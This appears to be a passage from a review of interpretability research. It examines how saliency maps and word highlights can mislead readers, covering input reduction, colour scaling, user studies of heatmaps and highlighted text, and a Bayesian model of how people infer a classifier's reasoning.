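Removing one word at a time does distinguish these two models, because deleting "good" lowers the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. But the reader would see "good" highlighted as evidence for a negative review, which makes sense only to someone who already knows how the model combines the words. The cause, according to Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, is that a heatmap over words suggests that the model adds up a weight for each word, which most neural networks do not do.

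Readers tend to mistakenly ignore highlights on function words such as "the" and "did", which look like noise, while a highlight on "wonderful" looks like a reason. In the beer-review experiment of Zhou and colleagues, articles such as "the" were the only evidence. A faithful highlight on "the" would have been the most important one on the page, but readers still could not have learned from it what "the" stood for.

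### Input reduction

Attribution methods highlight the words with the highest scores, whereas Feng and colleagues studied what happens when the words with the lowest scores are removed. They defined a word's importance as the confidence the model loses when that word is removed, a measure known as occlusion. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recomputes the scores for the remaining words, and repeats these steps as long as the model's answer stays the same. To save time, they estimated importance from the gradient, and they report that this selected the same words for removal as the full calculation. They also tried several deletions at each step to find the shortest possible input.

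Removing the words with the lowest importance scores from a question can leave words that don't convey what it asks, contrary to what readers would expect. One model answered questions about a paragraph in which John Jacob Astor gives Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction, which removes low-scoring words one at a time, cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

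Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, to an average of 2.3 words, and only the second sentence in SNLI, to an average of 1.5 words. They then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group saw the originals and another saw the shortened versions.

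| Task | People, original input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81 | 32 | 52 |
| VQA | 76 | 41 | 52 |
| SNLI, follows | 76 | 28 | 32 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76 | 61 | 64 |
| SNLI, neither | 55 | 53 | 51 |

The SQuAD row gives F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers. Workers also chose between the reduced version and a version of the same length with words deleted at random. Their choices were close to even on most tasks, so the words the model needed looked almost arbitrary to people.

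The last column shows the results after Feng and colleagues tried to fix this by training the models further to make uncertain predictions on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. The nonsensical reductions therefore came partly from overconfidence that ordinary training does not correct, although people still did much worse on most of the new reductions than on the original inputs.

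Input reduction does not prove that the model had read only "did" in the full question, because a one-word question is unlike anything in the training data and the model may treat it differently. A second example is stronger evidence because it takes only one deletion. A paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The least important word was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model kept its correct answer and its confidence. A heatmap made by deleting single words would leave "Broncos" uncoloured, which Feng and colleagues consider a strength of the heatmap because it exposes a fault in the model. When the fault appears only after several deletions, the heatmap of the full question looks sensible.

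The heatmaps were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting the word ranked least important moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. The score applies to a word in one particular sentence, and a reader who takes it as a sign of what the word means to the model is generalising from a number that a small edit may change.

### Language models and long prompts

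Feng and colleagues tested models that choose an answer. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, applied a similar procedure to language models that write text, deleting tokens from a prompt as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. One prompt, from Wikipedia, ended with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and Pythia, an open language model, continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". Pythia's continuation was the same after the researchers deleted "the Government for". Most readers would have guessed that "Government" led to "Treasury", and they would have picked the wrong word, although the prompts averaged about 39 tokens, so an earlier part of the text may have supplied the same information.

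Rakotonirina and colleagues mainly studied machine-generated prompts, which look like gibberish but make the model write the same continuation as a natural sentence. Some tokens in these prompts could not be deleted without changing the output, but could easily be replaced, often by any of hundreds of unrelated tokens. A method that deletes one token at a time would highlight such a token, even though the output requires only that some token fill that position. They report that some of their interventions have similar effects on natural text.

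More recent work confirms that large parts of a prompt can be removed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of the task, while preserving the propositional content of the output. On average, 65% of the characters were dispensable, with 86% for Llama-3.3-70B and 52% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Worked examples are repetitive, so some of this redundancy is harmless, and a character count doesn't show whether a person could still follow the remaining text. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 60 long prompts instead of deleting words from them. The rewritten prompts averaged 4% to 25% of the original length and produced similar outputs, but similarity was measured only by an automatic score. Unlike with the Llama models, the smaller of the two models tested tolerated more compression, so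 the effect of size may depend on the method.

These results show that many different subsets and wordings of a prompt can lead to the same output, so a highlight on one set of words is weak evidence that those words were necessary for the output or that the model interpreted them as a person would. They don't show that current models make the mistake with "Broncos" that Feng and colleagues described.

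Generated text adds another difficulty, because every output token has its own map. For a 200-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the first map has 200 scores and the last has 299, because the input by then includes the answer's earlier tokens. That makes 24,950 scores in total. A user who asks why the model recommended a certain restaurant is asking about the whole answer, and no single map corresponds to that question. In the map for the restaurant's name, most of the colour may fall on the answer's own words "I would recommend". Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the last token of a prompt has a disproportionate effect on the continuation, and much of that effect may be grammatical. In the funding example, "third" makes "of" a natural next word whatever the sentence is about.

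### Sound and heartbeats

A sound recording is a long series of pressure values, and a single value means as little as a single pixel. Cinà and colleagues note that in a time series, a single value may have a defined meaning while how it changes over time is harder to grasp. For example, each value in an electrocardiogram (ECG) is a voltage, but cardiologists diagnose from the shape and timing of the waves.

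*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a network that detects left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Its saliency map should highlight the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat. But the network could be using the spike's width, its height or its distance from the previous spike, and the map would highlight the spike in every case. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* likewise warns that a highlighted segment does not prove that the algorithm's reasoning follows the principles of heart disease.

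The first of these reviews considers saliency maps better suited to finding models that use the wrong part of an image than to explaining models that use the right part. Its example is a group of covid-19 models that relied on a marker outside the lungs in chest X-rays, which indicated a portable machine and therefore a sicker patient. The distinction is reasonable because a marker outside the lungs can't be a symptom of anything inside them, while a highlight on the lungs is compatible with both good and bad reasons for a prediction. But this reasoning assumes that the map is faithful. The watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues showed that a map can highlight a suspicious mark whether or not the model learned to use it as a shortcut.

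### Whether tables escape the problem

Cinà and colleagues argue that health records are different because a clinician knows which measurement each score belongs to. The clinician may still misjudge how the model uses those measurements.

Patterns across columns are one reason. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà and colleagues built an artificial table in which the outcome depends on

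x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂

where x₃ is either 0 or 1. To make this concrete, let x₁ be a hormone level relative to the average, and let x₃ be 1 for patients who take a certain drug. For a patient with a level of −1 who doesn't take the drug, the terms with x₁ add 1 to the sum. For a patient with the same level who does take it, they subtract 1. A clinician who sees only the first patient's scores may conclude that a low level raises the risk. She has identified the right column, and her conclusion is wrong for everyone who takes the drug. Cinà and colleagues treat this interaction as a high-level feature.

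Correlated columns cause a different kind of error. Suppose a database stores the same laboratory result in two columns. One model computes 2x₁ and another computes x₁ + x₂. Their predictions are the same for every patient, but a faithful map attributes the first model's prediction entirely to the first column and the second model's prediction equally to both. The first map shows only that the first model doesn't use the second column, so the clinician can't conclude from it that the second column is unrelated to the risk of disease.

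A well-known dispute over correlated variables concerned COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin argues that the accusation did not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and COMPAS may depend on race only through those two. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as a general risk of using one model to explain another. Methods that query the original model directly carry less of this risk, since they can't credit a variable that the model never receives. But even if a faithful method marked "criminal history" as the main factor for a defendant, a judge who understood the term still couldn't tell from the attribution score how far the column was standing in for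 age or race.

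## How colour and layout change what readers see

The settings used to turn attribution scores into colours affect which parts of an image or sentence look important. Even when every score is correct, the display can hide some scores and exaggerate others.

### From score to colour

Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog". The probability of that label is 60 percentage points higher for the photograph than for a black image, and Integrated Gradients divides those 60 points among five patches. The table gives the brightness of each patch, from 0 (black) to 255, in two common displays. Both show absolute values, so they ignore minus signs.

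| Patch | Score | Brightness, linear scale | Brightness, clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 50 | 255 | 255 |
| Eye | 10 | 51 | 255 |
| Muzzle | 8 | 41 | 204 |
| Collar | −10 | 51 | 255 |
| Grass | 2 | 10 | 51 |

The eye raised the probability of "dog" by 10 points and the collar lowered it by 10, but they look the same in both displays. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, consider it dangerous to drop the sign and suggest green for positive scores and red for negative ones. They often found negative scores right beside positive ones, probably because networks detect edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. Showing both then adds clutter and little information. In other cases a whole feature has a negative score, which makes it evidence against the label. They recommend showing experts both signs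 at first, and leaving out the negative scores only if they are mostly redundant.

A linear scale gives the highest score full brightness and every other score a proportional share. It follows what Sundararajan and colleagues call graphical integrity, the principle that a feature with twice the score should look twice as bright. They admit this is hard to achieve exactly, since people don't perceive brightness linearly. A linear scale also hides low scores. The grass, for example, has a brightness of 10, which people can't distinguish from black.

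In real images, pixels with low scores often account for most of the total attribution. For a photograph of a fireboat spraying water, a linear display showed the jets on the left but not the boat or the jets on the right. It looked much like a map of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, about 150,000 out of a million pixels would have to be visible to show 80% of the total.

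Clipping solves this by treating every score above a limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of 10, the grass becomes visible, but the ear now looks no brighter than the eye, although its score is five times as high. In Sundararajan and colleagues' fireboat example, the brightest pixel had 25 times the score of the faintest pixel needed to show 75% of the attribution, so the faint pixel had a brightness of about 10. Clipping all scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the faint pixel's brightness to about 50, which is bright enough to see. They call the goal of making most of the attribution visible "coverage". Clipping at this level also makes the top 1% of pixels all look the same.

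Both displays in the table also normalise each image separately, so the highest score in each gets full brightness. Suppose the five patches in another photograph have scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.08, −0.1 and 0.02. After normalisation, its map looks identical to the first one. But these scores add up to 0.6 percentage points instead of 60, so the model's prediction score for this photograph is almost the same as for a black image. A common scale would reveal the difference, but would leave the second map completely black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend printing the class name and the prediction score beside every map, which would at least warn the reader.

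The colour scale has to suit the scores. A sequential scale runs from dark to bright and works well for scores that start at zero. A diverging scale, such as blue through white to red, has a neutral colour for zero and a different hue for each sign. If software puts scores from −50 to 50 on a sequential scale, a patch that had almost no effect gets a medium brightness. The grass, with a score of 2, would have a brightness of 133, higher than the collar's 102.

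Finally, the software has to combine the colours with the image. Colours laid over the picture can obscure the details that a reader wants to check, while a separate map beside the picture makes it hard to see which pixels the colours belong to. Converting the photograph to greyscale stops its colours from clashing with the map's, but removes colour information that the model had. Sundararajan and colleagues also tried outlines. Their software fills small holes in the map, removes stray specks, groups the remaining pixels into connected regions and draws only the borders of the regions with the highest total scores. The photograph stays visible, but the reader can no longer see differences in score within a region. Cleaning up the map can also misrepresent a model that relies on a speckled texture.

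### What ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested some of these choices on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. Five ophthalmologists, two per image, compared pairs of displays of the same Integrated Gradients scores. On 87 images, they preferred a linear display about two to one over a clipped one, which gave full brightness to everything above the 95th percentile. They preferred the linear display although they criticised it more often for missing important features. They criticised the clipped display more often for highlighting irrelevant features, and the researchers concluded that its clipping was probably too aggressive.

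In a comparison on 51 images, the ophthalmologists preferred outlines to the clipped display, again by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 cases where they did not prefer the outlines, they said the outlines had missed important features.

The study measured which display doctors thought supported their evaluation better, not whether it made their diagnoses more accurate. A highlight that a doctor considers irrelevant may be the one a developer most needs to see. For example, one of the clipped maps highlighted a notch in the photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that certain cameras were used more often for certain kinds of case, which would make the notch a shortcut for the model. A display tuned to doctors' preferences might leave out such a highlight. The researchers also warn that optimising for agreement between doctor and model would encourage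 confirmation bias.

### Heatmaps, contours and masks

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways of drawing the same saliency map. A heatmap gives every score its own colour. A contour display draws lines through points of equal score, like the height lines on a hiking map. A binary mask shows the pixels that score above a threshold, without distinguishing between their scores, and hides the rest.

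Zhao and colleagues recruited 90 people, assigned 30 to each type of display, and gave each person 60 images with an outlined object. They deliberately chose imperfect Grad-CAM maps. A third of the maps covered the object and much else, a third covered only part of the object, and a third covered part of the object and some of the area outside it. For every image, participants saw the same map drawn with nine different settings, such as nine thresholds for the mask, and selected all the versions that captured the object well. The number selected, from zero to nine, measures how readily readers accept that a map matches an object.

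The type of display made little difference when a map matched the object poorly, but it mattered more as the match improved. Zhao and colleagues measured the match as the area shared by map and object divided by the area covered by either, so a perfect match is 1. In their statistical model, a 0.1 improvement in the match led readers to accept about 0.8 more of the nine versions for heatmaps and contours, but about 0.4 more for masks. For one picture of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted three masks made from the same scores. The map had two bright regions with a darker band across the bear's waist. The participant who saw heatmaps seemed to overlook the band, whereas the masks cut the bear in two.

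Readers were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted 3.6 versions on average when the map extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it left parts of the object out, although the instructions had told them to check for both problems. They accepted the most oversized maps with contours (4.2) and heatmaps (3.9) and the fewest with masks (2.6). They were also less forgiving of oversized maps when the scores were spread over a complicated pattern. A plausible reason is that readers discount faint colours around an object, which a mask doesn't let them do. But the faint colours may mark background that the model used, in which case a reader who discounts them will overestimate how much the object contributed to the prediction.

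For masks and contours, readers preferred a low threshold when the map covered too little of the object and a higher one when it covered too much. A designer can therefore make the same scores appear to match an object better or worse by changing the threshold. For heatmaps, the lower limit, below which all scores get the darkest colour, influenced readers more than the upper limit did.

All these judgements were about the overlap between a map and an object, so they concern plausibility, not faithfulness. The experiment also used only Grad-CAM, whose broad blobs are easier to compare with an object than the scattered pixels of gradient-based maps.

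The results make it hard to compare attribution methods by asking people which map they prefer, because a method may do well just by colouring a larger area. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) controlled for this in a user study with 43 participants and 150 photographs. It compared its own method with three others, including Grad-CAM, and trimmed each of the other maps to its top pixels so that the highlighted area exactly matched that of its own method. This rules out area as an explanation for differences in people's responses, but it also means participants judged trimmed versions of the other maps.

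### Colour scales and the CUE model

A display can fail a reader at several points, and Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, separate them in a model called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). It has three stages, each of which depends on a property of the explanation:

1. *Perception* depends on legibility, or how clearly the reader can make out the parts of the display.
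2. *Comprehension* depends on readability, or how easily she can work out what the display says.
3. *Interpretation* depends on interpretability, or how well it supports conclusions about why the model gave its output.

In the dog example, a reader who can't see the grass at brightness 10 has a problem with legibility. A reader who sees the collar but doesn't know that the colours don't distinguish positive from negative values has a problem with readability. A reader who understands the display but can't tell whether the model responded to the ear's shape or its texture has a problem with interpretability. A reader's goals, familiarity with charts and knowledge of the subject also affect what she takes from the display.

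Labarta and colleagues tested the model by varying the colours of heatmaps. They used BWR, which runs from blue through white to red; Coolwarm, a similar but softer scale; and Cividis, a blue-to-yellow scale designed for people with colour vision deficiency. In March 2025 they recruited 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking platform, including 78 who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 images with maps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, judged whether the model's prediction was correct, and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

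On average, participants judged 51.4% of the predictions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and reported 73% confidence. They recognised positive cases 70% of the time and negative cases only 33% of the time, which suggests they gave the same answer to most images regardless of the map. People with and without impairments performed about equally well, but those with impairments reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency.

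Labarta and colleagues expected Cividis to narrow these gaps. Instead, the gap in efficiency was larger with Cividis (effect size 0.52, where 0 means no difference between the groups) than with BWR (0.25), and largest with Coolwarm (0.69). They conclude that accessible colours do not guarantee an accessible explanation. One possible reason is that Cividis is a sequential scale, so signed scores near zero get a mid-tone that does not stand out from the other colours.

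However, the evidence for a difference between the colour scales is weak. The tests compared people with and without impairments within each colour scale, but no test compared one scale with another. The p-values reported for Cividis and Coolwarm are also far larger than effects of this size would produce in groups of 377 and 78 people, which suggests that these comparisons used much smaller groups.

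Labarta and colleagues also take the results as support for CUE, because colour affected how demanding people found the task while their accuracy stayed the same. But accuracy was near 50%, close to chance, so a bad colour scale could hardly have lowered it. An easier task, in which people do better than chance with at least one colour scale, could show whether problems of perception affect interpretation.

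### Coloured words

Text has similar problems when words are coloured to show their scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that people's reading of the colours depends on things unrelated to the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues left text out of their study on the grounds that software can simply give readers one number per word, but most software colours the words instead.

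Researchers showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English sentences from online reviews and told them that a model had classified each one by sentiment. Every word had a shade of red, and in each sentence the workers rated one word from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model. The researchers kept 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings after removing very long words and very slow answers.

Schuff and colleagues coloured the words using random scores instead of a model's, and drew new scores for every worker. Long words therefore did not tend to be redder than short ones, so any link between a word's length and its rating had to come from the readers.

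No rating counts as correct, because nothing determines whether a medium red should be a 4 or a 5. The analysis therefore looks for cases where words with the same colour tend to get different ratings. Schuff and colleagues used a generalised additive mixed model, which assumes that each rating reflects a hidden value for perceived importance:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the worker and the sentence

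Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the ratings, so an effect can rise and then fall. The worker adjustment accounts for people who give high or low ratings to everything. Six cut points divide the hidden scale into seven ranges, one for each rating. In this study, a value between 5.15 and 7.1 corresponds to a rating of 5. The full model also includes terms for combinations of two factors.

Colour had by far the strongest effect, so the workers mostly read the display as intended. But five other factors also had significant effects.

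Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word, but cannot fully explain the fall. Word length alone changed a rating by less than one step on the seven-point scale.

Readers seem to judge colours against each other instead of against a fixed scale. A word got lower ratings when it ranked lower among the scores in its sentence, even if its colour was the same. Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings, perhaps because readers who see a wider range of reds hesitate to give the highest rating. One worker described counting four levels of highlighting and choosing a 3 because the word had the third darkest. Normalisation makes this habit more of a problem because it removes information about how high the scores are overall.

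Ratings also rose as the workers went through the 150 sentences. They may have rated cautiously at first to leave room for more extreme colours later. Someone who looks at only a few explanations might therefore read them differently from someone who looks at hundreds.

The fifth factor was sentiment. Readers gave strongly positive and strongly negative words higher ratings than nearly neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues take this as a sign that readers partly substitute their own judgement of the sentence for the model's. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because they did not see why a full stop would matter.

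### Which effects replicated

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with longer sentences and fact-checking as the supposed task. The 25 participants gave 3,750 ratings. Word length, sentence length and order of presentation again had significant effects, but ratings levelled off for words of about 15 characters instead of falling after eight, and the effect of order levelled off about halfway through the experiment. The effect of rank did not replicate, and the researchers did not test sentiment. Capitalised words now got higher ratings, as did numbers and expressions of time such as "today", which may seem more relevant to whether a statement is true.

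A third study replaced the random scores with real ones, computed with Integrated Gradients for a sentiment model. Sixty people each rated 50 sentences with ordinary colours and 100 with two alternative displays, giving 9,000 ratings. For the ordinary colours, word length and rank had significant effects on the ratings, but sentence length, order and sentiment did not.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports two more experiments of the same kind, with 150 English sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking task. One used random scores and 64 participants, and the other used SHAP scores from a language model and 36 participants. The table shows which factors had significant effects with ordinary colours. The first three columns of results come from Schuff and colleagues, and the last two come from the 2023 paper.

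| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank in sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
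| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

(The Wikipedia study describes the effect of capitalisation as reproduced in both experiments, but the p-value with SHAP scores is 0.71.)

Only the effect of word length appears in all five experiments. The evidence for sentence length is much weaker, and the evidence for sentiment comes from a single experiment. Some of the differences may come from the scores. Random scores are unrelated to the words, but a real sentiment model tends to give high scores to emotional words. This makes it harder to separate the effect of a word from that of its colour. All the participants were rating words for a study, and people who depend on a prediction might read the colours more carefully.

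### The colour of the next word

The Wikipedia experiments tested whether a word's rating also depends on the colours beside it. In "New York", for instance, a deep red on "New" might make a pale "York" look more important. The researchers compared neighbours that belong to a common phrase, such as "ice hockey", with neighbours that do not. They looked for both assimilation, where a darker neighbour raises the word's rating, and contrast, where it lowers the rating.

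With random scores, a word's left neighbour produced assimilation when the two words formed a phrase and the rated word had a medium colour. The right neighbour in a phrase had no significant effect. Neighbours on either side that did not form a phrase with the word produced contrast. This fits the idea that people read a familiar phrase as one unit and spread the colour across it, but compare the colours of unrelated words.

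The results differed with SHAP scores. The left neighbour had no significant effect, while the right neighbour in a phrase produced assimilation for pale words and contrast for words of medium colour. The researchers suggest this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. Both experiments show that the colours of neighbouring words can influence a rating, but a designer could not use the results to predict the direction of the effect.

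These results are another reason to score whole phrases, which Boyle and colleagues' tool allows. If "New York" has a single colour, readers can't compare its two halves. But the phrase would have a larger coloured area than a single word, which might make it look more important.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their third study. One was a bar chart in a separate area above the text, with a bar for each word. All bars have the same width, so a word's length doesn't affect the size of its bar, and the top and bottom of the chart give readers fixed reference points for 1 and 0.

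The bars removed the effect of word length. Surprisingly, they did not remove the effect of rank, even though readers could compare each bar with a fixed maximum. Readers also gave lower ratings overall with bars than with colours. A word's position in the sentence had a small but significant effect with bars, though it had made no difference with colours.

The other remedy was to change the colours in advance to cancel out the readers' expected errors. The statistical model from the first study predicts how important a word will look, given its colour and its other properties. The software computes

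b = u(s′, x) − u(s, x₀)

where u is the predicted importance, s the original score, s′ the score that the software will display, x the word's properties and x₀ those of a neutral reference word. If b is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the software makes it paler. If b is negative, it makes the word redder. Each change alters the ranking of the colours in the sentence, so the software goes through all the words many times. In the phrase "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and the other parts redder.

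According to the model's own predictions, correcting the colours removed between 76% and 100% of the bias in the sentences that Schuff and colleagues show. The correction worked much less well on people. It raised their ratings overall and replaced the old effect of word length with a different but equally distorting one. Sentence length and sentiment also significantly affected the ratings of corrected colours, though they had no significant effect on the ratings of ordinary colours in this study.

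Schuff and colleagues credit the correction with removing the effect of order, because ratings no longer changed as participants worked through the sentences. But order had no significant effect with the ordinary colours in this study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to correct. The method also deliberately gives up graphical integrity, since two words with the same score can get different colours. Giving that up would be worthwhile only if the predictions about readers were accurate.

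Bars are therefore the better choice when word length is the main concern. Neither remedy corrects for readers' own opinions about which words matter. Schuff and colleagues suspect that these opinions vary too much between people for a general correction to work, and that software would have to learn a separate correction for each reader.

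## How readers fill in the model's reasoning

Readers' opinions affect how important a red word looks, and they also supply most of the explanation for why it is red. Suppose a model labels a photograph "Gila woodpecker" and the saliency map is red around the bird's beak. Many readers will say that the model recognised the beak. As in the fatty liver example, these readers have supplied the concept themselves, and they have also assumed that the model used the beak as a reason for the label, as a birdwatcher would. Researchers have studied where these additions come from, and one group has tried to predict them with a formula.

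### Who marked the text, and why

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg borrow a distinction from social science between causal attribution, which identifies the events that led to a behaviour, and social attribution, which also assigns an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People attribute intentions even to things that have none. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes, and viewers credited the shapes with emotions and aims. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form may say that the system believes all doctors are men.

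Readers may infer the reasoning behind a model's highlights because people highlight texts for each other, and they do so for different purposes. A student may mark the main points of an article before knowing what the exam will ask. A lawyer may mark the sentences that support a case she has already decided to make. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers can understand a model's highlights in either way. They can take the marked words as a summary that contains everything that informed the decision, or as evidence for a decision that the model may have based on other words too.

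Taking a highlight as a summary and taking it as evidence can lead to different predictions about the model. In an invented example, a sentiment model labels the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative and highlights "disappointed". A reader who takes the highlight as a summary will predict the same label if the film were about Hawaii, since "Iran" is not highlighted. A reader who takes it as evidence can't rule out a different label. The label does change to positive, because the model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews.

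The model in this example was supposed to guarantee that the summary reading was correct. Like some of the models in the beer-review experiment, it has a selector that chooses words and a predictor that sees only those words. But the selector reads the whole review, so it can base a decision on "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label. Training the selector on highlights made by people would encourage this, because people avoid giving a country as a reason for a negative judgement.

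Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights from real models of this kind carry information that a reader would miss. They trained a classifier on the positions of the highlighted words, but not the words themselves. For one model, the classifier predicted the model's decisions with 69% accuracy on film reviews (guessing gives 50%) and 41% on news articles (guessing gives 25%). This doesn't prove that the model's predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

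They propose reversing the order, so that the model first predicts from the full text, then selects some words, and finally checks that it gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can safely take such highlights as some of the evidence, but not all of it. Ordinary saliency maps are also made after the prediction, so the summary reading is wrong for them too. They usually come without the final check, so the reddest words may not be enough to produce the label.

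### A formula for the reader

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people reason about a model much as they reason about another person. Without other information, people expect the model to make the same decisions they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label.

Let x be the image, e the saliency map and c a label. The reader's belief that the model chose c follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

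P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ over all labels c′ of p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is what the reader expected before seeing the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), measures how likely the reader would have been to produce this map as an explanation of c. It depends on how similar the map is to eᴾ, the map that people draw for that label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

sim(e, eᴾ) = Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᴾ / (√Σᵢ eᵢ² × √Σᵢ (eᵢᴾ)²)

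The similarity is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The exponential comes from Shepard's law of generalisation, a classic finding in psychology that people extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become less similar. The number λ determines how quickly this generalisation declines, and is the only part of the formula the researchers fitted to the responses.

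One of the images in their experiment could be labelled "toaster" or "quill". Suppose a reader gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 before seeing the map. The map has a similarity of 0.4 to the region people would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would mark for a quill. With λ = 5, the map favours "quill" by a factor of exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4. The odds of "quill" rise from 0.3 : 0.7 to about 3.2 : 1, so the reader now gives it a probability of 0.76. (These numbers are invented, but participants' beliefs about the image did shift from "toaster" to "quill", which was the model's answer.)

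In the formula, the reader treats the map as if a person had drawn it, and how the attribution method works plays no part. People asked to mark a husky would presumably mark the dog. Rudin's map for "transverse flute" highlighted the husky's face, so the theory predicts that readers would take it as support for "husky".

### How well the formula predicted people's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which the image classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the model had given. One was the true label, and the other was the model's wrong answer or, if the model was right, a label it often confused with the true one. Forty-one people guessed without a map and 46 with one. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people drew the regions they considered important for the true label and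 for the alternative.

Without a map, participants expected the model to be right in 73% of trials, although it was right on only 34% of the photographs. The averages in the researchers' regression show how often people guessed the model's label:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 33% | 47% |
| Model right | 86% | 83% |

The maps helped people notice mistakes, but even with a map they guessed the model's wrong label less than half the time. On 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made their guesses worse.

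*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) provides some evidence that people expect a model to be right because they project their own judgement onto it, rather than because they trust computers. Participants were more likely to assume the model was right on images they found easy themselves, and saliency maps weakened this tendency.

The theory's predictions for each photograph correlated strongly with the participants' answers (a rank correlation of 0.86, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance). This correlation overstates the theory's success, because part of each prediction is the group's average answer without a map, which the researchers measured. Adding the comparison of maps reduced the mean squared error by 0.014, which is a better measure of the theory's contribution. The reported changes in people's answers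 imply that a prediction from the no-map answers alone would have an error of about 0.035, so comparing maps removed roughly 40% of the error. That is a substantial share, but much of the maps' effect on people's beliefs remains unexplained.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the similarity measure with a plain sum of pixel differences. The predictions got worse, as expected if people compare regions rather than individual pixels, but only by 0.005.

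The theory describes the average of a group, and it requires collecting drawings for every image and label. Yang and colleagues did not test it on text or tables. It predicts only which label people think the model chose. A participant who correctly guesses "quill" may still be wrong about what the model responded to in the feather.

### Answering an easier question

The formula puts all of a reader's expectations into two terms, but psychologists distinguish several ways in which expectations distort judgement. One of these, attribute substitution, requires no opinion about the model. Kahneman and Frederick use the term for cases where people faced with a hard question answer an easier one, often without noticing. Schuff and colleagues relate this idea to highlighted text, and it would explain why some of their participants gave higher ratings to emotional words.

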